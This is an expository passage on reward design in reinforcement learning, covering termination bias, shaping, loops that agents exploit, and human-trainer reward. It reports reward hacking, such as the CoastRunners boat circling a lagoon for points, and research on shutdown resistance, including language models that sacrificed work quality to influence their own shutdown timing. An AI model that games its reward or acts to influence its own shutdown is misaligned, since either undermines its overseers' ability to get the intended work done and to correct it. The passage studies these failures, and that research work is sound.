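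The rule for ending episodes can change an agent's behaviour even when the ending carries no reward or penalty. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could press an emergency stop while a policy was acting, which ended the episode. In one test, the researchers set the reward for interventions to zero. The policy still learned to avoid them, because a stop cut off all the reward it could have earned by continuing, and its success rate at the task collapsed. To remedy this, the researchers recorded each stop as a truncation instead of a termination. A truncation also ends the episode, but the learner still counts the estimated value of the next state, so it no longer treats the stop as the loss of all future reward.

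### The sign of a learned reward

A designer who writes a reward by hand can check whether it favours long or short episodes. This bias is easier to miss in imitation learning, where the agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. In adversarial imitation learning, a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a move came from the expert, and the agent's reward rises with D. Two common formulas for this reward are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive.

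In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found that the sign of the reward could matter more than the expert's demonstrations. The positive formula gave agents an incentive to loop or take tiny steps near the expert's path, collecting reward without completing the task, while the negative formula gave them an incentive to end the episode early.

A three-state example shows the first problem. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. An imitator goes to the second state, back to the first, and then follows the expert's route to the goal. The backward move never appears in the demonstrations, so its reward is roughly zero. Even after the discriminator has adapted to this imitator, each move from the first state to the second has a reward of 0.3, and the final move has a reward of 0.477. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the expert's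 return is 0.77 and the imitator's is 1.06.

The bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls into a bad pose. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, which gave the agent the same positive reward at every step and no information about the expert. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed one that copied the demonstrations directly, because any constant positive reward encourages staying upright, which is most of what Hopper requires.

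The same positive reward formula failed in two tasks where speed mattered. In one, a simulated robot arm had to reach a block in as few frames as possible, and in the other it had to push one block next to another. With 600 demonstrations from people wearing virtual-reality headsets, the agent completely failed to recover the expert's behaviour.

A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can give positive or negative rewards. But early in training the discriminator easily tells the agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative and agents still tend to end their episodes to avoid more of them.

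Kostrikov and colleagues traced all of these failures to the assumption that the end of an episode is worth zero. Their fix adds an end state that the agent enters when the episode finishes and never leaves, and the discriminator learns a reward for that state as it does for any other state. The agent's final return then includes the discounted total of that reward. If experts usually reach the end, finishing becomes valuable, much as it did for the cleaning machine that kept receiving c. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrators.

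The repair has a weakness when an episode can end in several ways. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) called the two problems survival bias and termination bias, and tested remedies in five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, an episode ends early only if the agent reaches the goal. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door completes the task. RedBlueDoors ends when the blue door opens, even if the agent didn't open the red door first as required. DistShift ends when the agent reaches the goal or enters lava. The table gives the percentage of test runs in which agents completed the task.

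| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always negative | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Learned reward for the end state | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| Either sign, log D − log(1 − D) | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

The learned end-state reward did little better than chance in GoToDoor. Jena and colleagues attribute this to every ending leading to the same end state, so the wrong door can earn nearly as much as the right one. They used their own version of the method and only three training runs per condition, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the pattern. In a separate test, agents given a constant negative reward and no demonstrations went to the nearest door just to end the episode.

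They also calculated how high the discount factor γ must be before looping earns as much as finishing. Suppose a perfect discriminator gives R for each expert action and nothing for any other. The last expert action earns R and ends the episode. An agent that instead repeatedly takes a wrong action and then an expert one earns γR/(1 − γ²), which is at least R once γ reaches 0.618. Designers usually choose a much higher γ. If a wrong action earns −R, however, looping always earns less than finishing. A reward that can take either sign therefore helps, much as the two-sided gap reward deters dumping.

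Jena and colleagues tested the formula on tasks that an agent should finish, so their results don't contradict its earlier failure. Kostrikov and colleagues had found that it failed on tasks that reward survival, where a run of negative rewards early in training pushes the agent to end the episode.

The zero-value assumption persisted after 2018. *DERAIL* (2020) introduced two diagnostic tasks to expose it. In both, an agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out or leave for a terminal state, but every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards early endings does well when the rewards are −1 and badly when they are +1. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warned that implementations often still made this assumption, and that some network designs force the learned reward to keep the same sign until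 termination. It recommended comparing algorithms in episodes of fixed length, which removes the choice of when to stop. *LS-IQ* (2023) found the assumption in a later imitation method and replaced the zero with the end state's discounted return.

A related error has since appeared in agents that learn to reach goals without a hand-written reward. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) studies a method that learns from the relative frequency of the states an agent later visits. When a crash cuts a run short, comparing only the states the agent did visit makes its prospects look too good. Accounting for the missing part of the run improved both survival and success at reaching goals.

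### The potential at the end of an episode

The value of the end state also matters for potential-based shaping, which keeps its guarantee only if the potential is zero wherever an episode ends. After N steps, the terms that don't cancel are

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent's actions determine where the episode ends and how soon, so a first term other than zero can change which policy is best.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent can move to either of two terminal states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the agent starts from a state with zero potential, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the first state gives the higher shaped reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting both terminal potentials to zero restores the original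 rewards of 0 and 100.

The same leftover term can make an agent avoid finishing. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1, the goal's potential is −2 and γ is 0.9. Leaving out the starting potential, which is subtracted in either case, an agent one step from the goal gets 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 by finishing. It gets 0 by never finishing, because discounting shrinks the leftover term toward zero on an endless path.

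Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward on the last move to zero, but this moves the problem back a step, because the potential of the state before the end remains. The potential of the final state has to be zero instead, though the same state can keep its ordinary potential in runs that pass through it. Bahrpeyma adds that if the agent learns the potential during training, the designer has to explicitly set it to zero at the end of the run, because learning may not produce that value.

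Setting every terminal potential to zero can give an agent a shaping reward for failing. In an example from *Reward Machines* (2020), an agent has to fetch coffee without breaking any decorations. Breaking one ends the episode, and the move from a negative potential to zero gives the agent a shaping reward of 0.9 or 1.0. Delivering the coffee is still the best policy, because the shaping rewards add up to the same total on every route. But an agent that hasn't learned this yet can be misled, like Müller and Kudenko's agents that hovered around a square where an earlier episode had timed out.

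Some designers give up the guarantee on purpose. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) leaves terminal potentials non-zero for a stronger effect on learning speed.

### Training an agent to be indifferent to length

All of these repairs adjust what the agent receives at the end. Another approach is to train the agent to have no preference between shorter and longer episodes, but still to prefer some courses of action to others of the same length. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* as a way to keep advanced AI systems from resisting shutdown. They define preference by behaviour, so an agent that always picks one option prefers it, and an agent that picks at random has no preference.

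In their experiments, an agent collected coins on a small grid and could press a button that delayed the end of the run. The agent played the same grid many times in a row, and its reward for a coin of value v in run i was

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × v/m.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen a run of this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the largest coin total it could collect at the chosen length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long run twice gets a multiplier of 0.9 if it chooses long again and 1.11 if it switches. The agent cannot remember its earlier runs, so it can't alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that it does best by choosing each length with equal probability and then collecting as much as possible at that length.

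Thornley and colleagues measured randomness by the entropy of the agent's choices, which is 1 when the agent is equally likely to choose either of two lengths and 0 when it always chooses the same one. In their main test grid, agents trained with this reward averaged 0.99 and collected 90% of the coins available at the lengths they chose. Agents trained with ordinary coin rewards averaged 0.20 and collected 94%. Thornley and colleagues also removed the division by m, so that one length could pay more than the other. The entropy stayed above 0.5 as long as the larger coin was worth no more than ten times the smaller.

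Larger agents have since given similar results. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural-network agents that randomised between lengths on grids they had never seen, with entropies of about 0.75. In October 2026, a revised version of the paper replaced the original language-model results because the order of the answer options had partly caused them. In new tests on four language models, entropy was between 0.65 and 0.88 after the special training and below 0.06 after ordinary training.

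The revised tests also measured whether a model would accept lower-quality work to influence when it was shut down. In one example, writing a script to change the odds of a later shutdown lowered a legal brief's score by 2 points at either shutdown time, but raised the expected score from 5.10 to 5.50. A model that is neutral about how long it runs should decline to write the script. Models gave up quality in this way in 5 to 20 percentage points fewer answers after the special training than after ordinary training, so the special training weakened the tendency without eliminating it.

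Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that indifference to length can make an agent give up a great deal of reward. Even if a longer run let the agent collect a thousand times as many coins, it would still choose the short run half the time, and the loss has no upper limit. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness ignores this loss, but they expect such agents to be useful in practice, where they would act as if they could not affect the odds of shutdown. The grid experiments don't settle whether that expectation is right.

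When an agent is rewarded for each step, getting it to randomise between finishing early and staying only partly solves the problem. Suppose the cleaning machine can finish after one step for a reward of 50 or stay for 100 steps at 1 each. Dividing each total by the best total available for a run of that length gives both choices the maximum score, so the trained machine still stays for all 100 steps in half its runs.

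The training does not discourage an agent from closing the gap slowly, because fast and slow repairs can take place in runs of equal length. Thornley and colleagues rely on the discount factor to make agents complete tasks sooner, which works when the reward comes on completion. If each step of progress earns the same reward regardless of its size, no discount factor makes one large repair better than ten small ones. In a ten-step run at γ = 0.99, an agent that closed the gap immediately and then waited would collect about 10% of the available reward, while one that spread the repair over all ten steps would collect the maximum and count as fully useful.

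## Simulated agents rewarded for progress

Most recorded cases of agents learning that leaving a gap open can earn reward come from simulations. Textbooks and lectures often cite three of them: a bicycle, a soccer robot and a racing boat. Their rewards differed more than the retellings suggest, and only the bicycle agent was clearly rewarded for closing a gap without being penalized for widening it.

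### The bicycle

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) set out to teach a simulated rider to balance and then to ride to a goal. Balancing needed no reward for progress. Randløv (1998) describes that half of the work in a Danish article, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* The learner received the bicycle's lean, the position of the handlebars and how fast both were changing. At each time step it chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight, and its only feedback was a penalty for falling over. The longest of its first 151 rides covered 7 metres. Learners fell about 500 times on average before they could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

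To teach the agent to ride a bicycle to a goal, Randløv and Alstrøm at first rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. According to their description, which Klassen quotes, the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. This is a one-sided gap reward, and the agent kept reopening the gap. It moved away from the goal without penalty on one half of each circle and earned reward for coming back on the other half.

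Randløv and Alstrøm correctly noted that their reward function rewarded the circling, but circling around the starting point was probably not the policy with the highest return. Suppose the agent earned 1 for each metre by which it approached the goal. A circle with a radius of 30 metres is about 188 metres long and brings the rider 60 metres closer on its inward half, so circling earns about 0.32 per metre ridden. Riding straight at the goal earns 1 per metre. If the goal is 1,000 metres away, circling earns more in total than the straight ride only after about 3,100 metres. A perfect maximiser would ride nearly all the way to the goal and then start circling there. That plan has a higher return than circling at the start, whatever the discount factor. The same is true if the reward was a flat amount for every step towards the goal, because a straight ride earns the reward on all its steps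 and a circle on only half.

The learner had found a loop that earned reward but missed one that earned more. Perhaps it could not yet hold a straight course for long, since a steady curve may be easier to ride, or perhaps it settled on the first habit that brought in reward. Either way, a one-sided reward can trap a learner in a loop that a perfect maximiser would reject.

Klassen's lecture illustrates the repair by giving its row of states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, so a step back loses the 3 that a step forward gains. With the ordinary penalty of 1 per step, a round trip now has a total reward of −2 instead of 1. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got their rider to balance and reach the goal.

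Harutyunyan and colleagues built their grid world as a minimal copy of the bicycle problem. They ran it 50 times, with episodes of up to 10,000 steps, and agents with a direct bonus got worse as training went on. The copy is not exact, because agents received the bonus of 1 for choosing "right" or "down" in any square, whether or not they got closer to the goal. At the discount factor of 0.99, stepping back and forth forever earns a discounted total of about 50. If a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is, pushing "down" against the bottom edge forever earns 100, even though the agent's distance from the goal never changes. An agent one square from the goal would then need a prize of more than 99 to make finishing worthwhile.

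The same researchers also gave a direct bonus in a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. The agent received 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction the pole leaned. The bonus did much less harm in this task. One likely reason is that the goal is to keep the pole balanced for as long as possible, so an agent that prolongs the episode to collect the bonus is also doing what the designer wants.

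### The soccer robot

Ng, Harada and Russell relayed the case of a soccer robot in their 1999 paper on shaping. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) write in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that the robot received reward for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate rapidly. Parr (2024) adds in *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides, that the robot never tried to score.

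If the gap is the distance between robot and ball, the robot was also reopening it. Each touch closed the gap, and moving away was not penalised. But the reward was a fixed amount per touch, however far the robot had come, which would explain why its loop was so much tighter than the bicycle's. The bicycle earned the same 0.32 per metre on a circle of any size, so its reward did not favour a particular radius, whereas a robot rewarded per touch does best with the smallest movement that counts as a new touch. The vibration also suggests that the robot had to break contact to be rewarded again, since otherwise it could have leaned on the ball. If the gap is instead measured by the real task, which was scoring, the robot never closed it.

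*Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) describes a simulated soccer team whose reward rule would make vibrating nearly worthless. Andre and Teller produced the eleven players by genetic programming, which repeatedly recombines and mutates the better programs in a population. Goals were too rare at first to guide this search, so they added smaller rewards for approaching the ball, kicking it and keeping it in the opponents' half.

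Each of these rewards was limited. The reward for approaching depended on the ratio of the player's new distance from the ball to its starting distance, so a player could not increase it indefinitely by running away and coming back. A kick counted in full only if the ball rolled out of kicking range. The three rewards together totaled at most 0.111 points, while a goal was worth 1 point, so a team that had learned to score had little to gain from them.

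The team won one match, drew one and lost one at the 1998 RoboCup, an international competition for soccer-playing programs, and 17 teams placed above it. Andre and Teller report no comparison with uncapped rewards, so the result does not establish how much trouble the caps prevented. The design does show that a designer can stop a loop by limiting the total reward available from it, instead of penalizing every backward step.

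### The boat that never finished

The boat comes from CoastRunners, a racing game described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course, and OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps to reach them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

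The boat looks like the bicycle on film, but it earned nothing for reducing its distance to the finish, so it was not exploiting a reward for closing that gap. It was a case of not finishing, because the agent could earn more on the way than by completing the course. If we count standing targets as the gap, the agent did not reopen it either, because the game put the targets back without reducing the agent's reward. Similarly, the animal in the earlier example became hungry again through its own metabolism, without losing any reward.

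The bicycle and the boat need different fixes. Subtracting reward for backward movement would fix the bicycle, but the boat had no reward for forward movement to offset. Adding potential-based shaping for the boat's position on the track would not help, because such shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policy under the existing reward, and circling earned more points than any normal race. A reward for finishing could work if it exceeded everything the boat could still earn in the lagoon. OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback or carrying over a common-sense reward from similar games as research directions, but did not report that any of these had fixed the boat's behavior.

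Retellings often lose this distinction. DeepMind (2020) describes the boat's points as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy, which implies that they were added to a sound reward for finishing. In OpenAI's account, the points were the game's own score. Parr's slides describe the bicycle's extra reward as a reward for balancing, which would make the circling a kind of lingering, like that of the cleaning machine that earns a point for each step on duty. Forbes and colleagues say the bicycle rode in small circles to collect reward for moving near the goal, but the original circles were up to 100 metres across and around the starting point. Anyone who counts cases of gap preservation from secondary sources will therefore misclassify some of them.

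### When the gap is the agent's own ignorance

Some agents receive reward for learning itself, which is useful when the task's own reward is rare. Forbes and colleagues describe a common method in which a separate network predicts what will happen next, and the agent earns reward for the network's errors. The agent therefore goes where it has something to learn. But it is rewarded for the size of the gap between the prediction and what happens, not for closing it, so it earns the most where the gap never closes. In one experiment, researchers put a screen showing random images in a simulated maze, and the agent stopped to watch it. Forbes and colleagues mention a similar problem in an agent learning to play Pokémon, where the bushes vary randomly.

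In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed instead rewarding the agent for improvement in its predictions, which is now usually called learning progress. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner tested a version on a robot in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007). Their system divides the robot's possible experiences into regions, records the prediction errors in each, and calculates progress as an earlier average error minus the current average.

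Three activities with made-up error rates show what this does.

| Activity | Error before | Error now | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Pure chance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Learnable | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Whereas an agent rewarded for error chooses a purely random activity, one rewarded for progress chooses a learnable activity and leaves once its errors stop falling. It has no reason to stay with material it has mastered or cannot learn, because its error is constant in both cases. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner's robot behaved this way, starting with situations that were easy to learn, moving on to harder ones, and avoiding those where there was nothing to learn. Such an agent seeks out larger gaps, which counted as a form of gap preservation for the cleaner that chose the dirtiest room, but here the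 designer wants the agent to do this.

Forgetting complicates this. If the agent loses reward whenever its errors rise, progress is a two-sided gap reward, and forgetting a skill and then relearning it earns nothing overall. But the system may not detect a rise in errors on a skill the agent has stopped practising. Neural networks often lose an old skill while training on a new one. Suppose an agent is learning two skills in one network, and a day's practice at one lowers its failure rate from 1 to 0 but lets the other's return to 1. The agent starts with neither skill and practises them on alternate days. The table gives its daily reward under three ways of counting progress.

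| What the reward counts | First day | Each later day |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in the practised skill only | 1 | 1 |
| Progress minus any loss, in both skills | 1 | 0 |
| Absolute change, in both skills | 1 | 2 |

Under the first rule, the agent can earn 1 a day forever without ever having both skills at once. If it could learn both permanently, by mixing them in the same day's practice, it would earn 2 in total and then nothing. Forgetting increases the agent's total reward, just as fasting increased the animal's, because no reward is subtracted when the gap grows.

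An agent would have to plan ahead to neglect a skill for the sake of relearning it. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner's robot considered only the progress it expected at the next step, so it could not have planned this. But an agent like that could still end up repeatedly neglecting and relearning skills. When progress on its current skill runs out, an earlier one has become learnable again, and an occasional random attempt is enough for the agent to discover this. Its behavior would look the same whether or not it had planned the cycle.

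One remedy, from Schmidhuber's later work, is to measure progress by testing the agent's old and new models on its whole history of observations. If the new model is better on recent data but worse on old data, the agent gets credit only for the net improvement, as in the second row of the table. The drawback is that the system has to keep the history and test on it repeatedly.

Other systems use the absolute change in competence. *CURIOUS* (2019), by Cédric Colas and colleagues, describes a simulated robot arm that chooses which types of goal to practise by how quickly its success rate on each is changing, in either direction. Counting declines leads the arm back to skills it is losing, though it may at first seem to make the problem worse. An agent that counted only improvement would avoid those skills because its progress on them is negative.

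A planner that received this absolute change as its own reward would have the strongest incentive of the three, since it would earn 1 for forgetting and another 1 for relearning. CURIOUS avoids this by using the change in competence only to choose which goals the arm practises, through a simple rule that doesn't look ahead. The network that controls the arm is rewarded for reaching its current goal and gains nothing from having forgotten how. Training a single far-sighted agent to both choose goals and reach them would remove this protection, and so might training a language model that sets problems for itself.

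Taking the absolute value also restores some of the agent's attraction to activities that depend on pure chance. Suppose an agent succeeds at an activity half the time by luck, and the system compares its last ten attempts with the ten before. The true change is zero, but the two success rates will differ by about 0.18 on average. If the agent really is improving, from 45% to 55%, the average absolute difference is about 0.20, so the system can hardly distinguish improvement from chance. With 100 attempts in each group, the average difference due to chance falls to about 0.06, but the system is then slower to detect when a skill starts to decline.

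### How often designers write faulty rewards

Anecdotes like the one about the bicycle can't show how common loops are, because people don't report uneventful runs. A systematic audit is a better guide because it also includes rewards that caused no visible trouble.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, 2021) examined 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train simulated or real cars. They included every such paper they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten in detail. Only one of the ten had published its reward function, discount factor, rule for ending episodes and time step length in full, so they relied mostly on writing to the researchers.

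| Check | Papers |
|---|---|
| Reward includes hints about how to drive | 13 of 19, and arguably 2 more |
| Hints kept separate from the true reward | 0 of 8 |
| Reward prefers crashing halfway to staying parked | 7 of 9 |
| Reward demands safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's | 0 of 9 |
| Designers tuned the reward by trial and error | 8 of 8 |

The hints in the 13 papers included staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, not changing lanes and steering straight, so not all 13 papers used one-sided gap rewards. But Knox and colleagues closely examined eight papers for any discussion of whether their hints left the best policy unchanged, and found none. Nobody had therefore ruled out in advance that an agent could gain reward by repeating a loop.

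The preference for crashing is a different fault, and in a sense the opposite one. A car that earns more by crashing halfway than by staying parked has too strong an incentive to set off. Take a reward of 1 for each kilometre of progress and a penalty of P for a crash. A car that crashes once every N kilometres earns N − P between crashes, so driving beats staying parked as soon as N is greater than P. A designer who wants no more than one crash in 100,000 kilometres would have to make a crash cost as much as 100,000 kilometres of progress earns. The most cautious reward in the sample would still approve of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the estimate for drunk teenagers. (One of the nine papers used a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be held to the standards of real roads.)

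These figures describe which behaviour earns the most reward, but they leave out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. A learner might never discover that crashing earns more reward, or it might crash for lack of skill even under a good reward. Most of the papers that shaped their rewards judged the trained cars by other measures and did not report the return, so it is hard to tell whether the cars' behaviour came from the reward.

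Knox and colleagues saw no blatant loops in the driving papers. The closest case was the racing car, which kept returning to the centre of the track when a better line was available, because its reward favoured the centre. They suggest that they may have found nothing worse because designers work by trial and error, and a designer who sees a car going round in circles changes the reward before publishing. They suspect that designing rewards this way is widespread in other fields, and Booth, Knox and colleagues also describe experts using ad hoc trial and error to arrive at frequent, detailed rewards. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that driving researchers often formulated the parts of their rewards inadequately and had no common standard for them.

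Published work is biased in both directions about how often learners find loops. Anecdotes overstate the frequency, while finished reward functions understate it because their designers have already removed the loops they noticed. The bicycle example came from a reward function that Randløv and Alstrøm abandoned, and we know about it only because they described their first experiments as well as their last.

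Tuning removes only the loops that one learning method finds in the time the designer allows. A loop that the designer never saw may still be the most rewarding policy, and a longer run or a more capable learner could find it. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the agents they used for tuning. Harutyunyan's grid world shows why this could matter, since its agents looked better early in training than they did later.

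Knox and colleagues propose a check that doesn't depend on spotting an obvious failure. When a trained agent does something odd, the designer edits the behaviour out of the recorded run, changes as little else as possible, and calculates the return of both versions. If the version with the odd behaviour earns more, the reward function probably encourages it. For the bicycle, the designer would compare the recorded circles with a ride of the same length that heads for the goal. By the calculation above, riding 500 metres straight at the goal would earn about three times as much as circling for 500 metres, so the check would miss the fault in the reward function. It would find the fault only if the designer let both rides run for several kilometres.

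Recent controlled experiments have measured failure rates only for rewards and tasks that the researchers chose in order to study the problem. Every run with the one-sided reward failed on Khabibullaev and Dandekar's small grid, but a larger prize or a penalty for movement could have produced a very different rate. To estimate how often designers' rewards produce loops in general, someone would have to collect reward functions before any tuning, train several kinds of learner on each, and count the runs that circle or never finish.

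## Reward given by human trainers

A designer who writes a reward function can calculate in advance whether an agent would gain reward by going around a loop. Someone who trains an agent with praise and scolding has no such function to check. The trainer reacts to one move at a time, and the reward for a loop is the sum of those reactions. People who teach this way tend to praise a step in the right direction even when it only undoes a step in the wrong one. A dog that wanders into a flower bed hears "bad dog" on the way in and "good dog" on the way out. If the praise for coming out and continuing on its way outweighs the scolding, the dog gains from the detour.

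### The dog in the garden

Ho, Littman and colleagues looked for such loops in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015). Their virtual garden is a three-by-three grid of tiles. A path leads from the bottom-left tile up the left side and along the top to a house in the top-right corner, and the other four tiles are garden. The trainer has to teach a dog to follow the path to the house, which takes four moves: up, up, right, right.

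In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online used a slider to rate every possible move from every tile, 24 in all, each shown in isolation and made by a different dog. The slider ran from a mild shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). Ho and colleagues then added up each person's ratings for a loop of six moves: up, up, right, down into the garden, down again, and left onto the first tile of the path. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, and the mean total was +1.20.

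Three moves in the loop bring the dog one tile closer to the house and three take it one tile further away, so a two-sided gap reward would total zero. But a trainer who judges whether each move was right will approve of four: the three toward the house and the last one, which leads away from the house but takes the dog out of the garden. If praise is worth 0.5 and a scolding −0.5, the loop earns the dog 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1.

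A shorter loop is even more rewarding. From the tile next to the house, the dog can step down into the garden, left onto the path, then up and right back to the start, for one scolding and three praises. Suppose entering the house earns a treat worth 1 and ends the game. Going round the loop forever is worth 0.81 with a discount factor γ of 0.8, so the dog should go in, but 2.09 with γ = 0.9, so it should stay outside.

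In a cluster analysis, about half the participants (17) fitted this simple picture of a trainer, praising correct moves and punishing wrong ones. Another 17 rewarded any move onto the path, even one away from the house, so a dog could earn praise by pacing back and forth. Only one person gave feedback that would have suited a reward maximiser. Yet about nine in ten participants said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all.

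Since every move came from a different dog, no trainer in this experiment saw a dog go round the loop. In the second experiment, another 37 people each trained a single dog over eight game days, believing that their bonus depended on how well it later performed alone. The dog actually followed a script in which it began badly, improved, walked perfectly on days six and seven, and went round the six-move loop on day eight. The rewards for the loop still added up to +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 trainers gave it a positive total.

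The trainers' daily estimates of the dog's ability followed the script closely, so they knew how good it was. They praised correct moves less as the dog improved, but did not stop praising them. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested whether the loop would stop earning a net positive reward if training went on longer. With 41 new trainers, the dog walked perfectly for seven days before it went round the loop. The mean total reward for the loop fell to +0.19, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The trainers still praised correct moves, so other loops may still have earned a net positive reward.

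Gradually reducing praise therefore weakens the incentive, but only after the dog has learned the task. A learner that discovers the loop early may never have the run of perfect days that leads trainers to praise it less.

The 2019 paper also tested whether combining physical and verbal feedback on one scale had confused people, who might see a shock as an incentive but a scolding as a message. One group of 40 could use only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub or biscuit), and another 40 could use only words. At least one loop gave the dog a net reward, judged by the person's own account of what dogs prefer, for 36 people in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group.

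### Trainers meet real learners

A scripted dog cannot exploit its trainer, so in three further experiments with 180 people each, Ho and colleagues replaced the script with learning algorithms. Four of the six algorithms treated feedback as reward to be maximized, and the other two treated it as evidence about which moves the trainer considered correct. Each trainer taught one learner for ten game days, and a day ended when the learner reached the house or had made ten moves.

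Trainers taught all the learners to stay on the path. They could generally teach the whole task to the learners that treated feedback as evidence, but they had much less success with the reward maximisers, which often stayed on the path collecting praise instead of going in. The results were similar when the dogs never made random moves, and when the pupil was a virtual four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

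Algorithms that were better at maximising reward tended to do worse at the task they were being taught. Those that planned ahead with a model of the garden completed the task less often than those that learned by trial and error. The trainers didn't cut the praise that the planners were exploiting, and in the first of the three experiments they gave planners slightly more of it.

In simulations, all six algorithms could learn the task from a teacher who gave a large reward for entering the house and punished steps backwards or into the garden, so the task itself was not the problem. Hardly any of the human trainers in the first rating experiment had used anything like that scheme.

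### Positive circuits

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, studied the same problem from the learner's side. They call a loop with a net gain in human reward a positive circuit, and they expected to find many because trainers are generous. In an earlier study by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, 69.8% of reward signals were positive. Of the 46 people in Knox and Stone's own records who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game, but their trainers still gave more reward than punishment.

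Knox and Stone ran six experiments with agents that learn a model of their trainer. The trainer presses one key for reward (+1) and another for punishment (−1), and the agent learns to predict the feedback for each action in each state. It then uses these predictions as its reward function and plans its actions to maximise the discounted total. In the grid tasks, a simulated robot has to find water in a maze of 30 squares, at least 19 moves from the start. In the car tasks, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it reaches the top of one. In the table of results, "restarts" means that the agent is moved to the start when it reaches the goal and experiences this as part of one endless task.

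| Task | Discount factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car, ends at the goal | 0 to 1 | With γ = 1, the worst possible score for all 19 trainers' models; with 0.99, for 18 |
| Grid, ends at the goal | 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1 | Full success for 10 of 10 agents with γ = 0, 7 of 8 with 0.7, 5 of 10 with 0.9 and 1 of 7 with 1 |
| Grid, restarts at the goal | 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1 | Full success for 14 of 20 agents with γ = 0.9, 19 of 23 with 0.99 and 12 of 23 with 1 |
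| Grid, agent plans mostly near its own position | 0.99 | Much worse than full planning, with or without restarts |
| Car, restarts at the goal | 0 to 1 | Better than without restarts from γ = 0.3 upwards, but poor above 0.9 |
| Grid with a pit as well as a goal | 0.99 | Best with restarts and full planning |

In the second and third rows, full success means reaching the goal five times within 300 steps. The counts in the second row follow from the significance tests that Knox and Stone report.

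The first experiment shows that the agents failed because they were good at getting reward. It reused models of 19 trainers from an earlier study, so the reward function stayed the same while γ varied. For every model, the agent with γ = 1 collected more predicted reward per episode than the agent with γ = 0, but never reached the top of the hill. Knox and Stone watched five of these agents, and all five were moving in circuits.

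Those trainers had originally taught agents with γ = 0, and they might have behaved differently with a far-sighted agent. In the second experiment, each trainer therefore taught an agent with the same discount factor that Knox and Stone were testing. With γ = 0, all trainers gave mostly positive reward, but with 0.99 or 1, most gave mostly negative reward. One trainer with a γ = 0.9 agent remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work. Overall, two thirds of trainers still gave more reward than punishment. Their adaptation to the discount factor usually failed to prevent positive circuits, which appeared in 35 of the 42 trainers' models, including half of those from trainers who mostly punished.

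### Short sight and endless tasks

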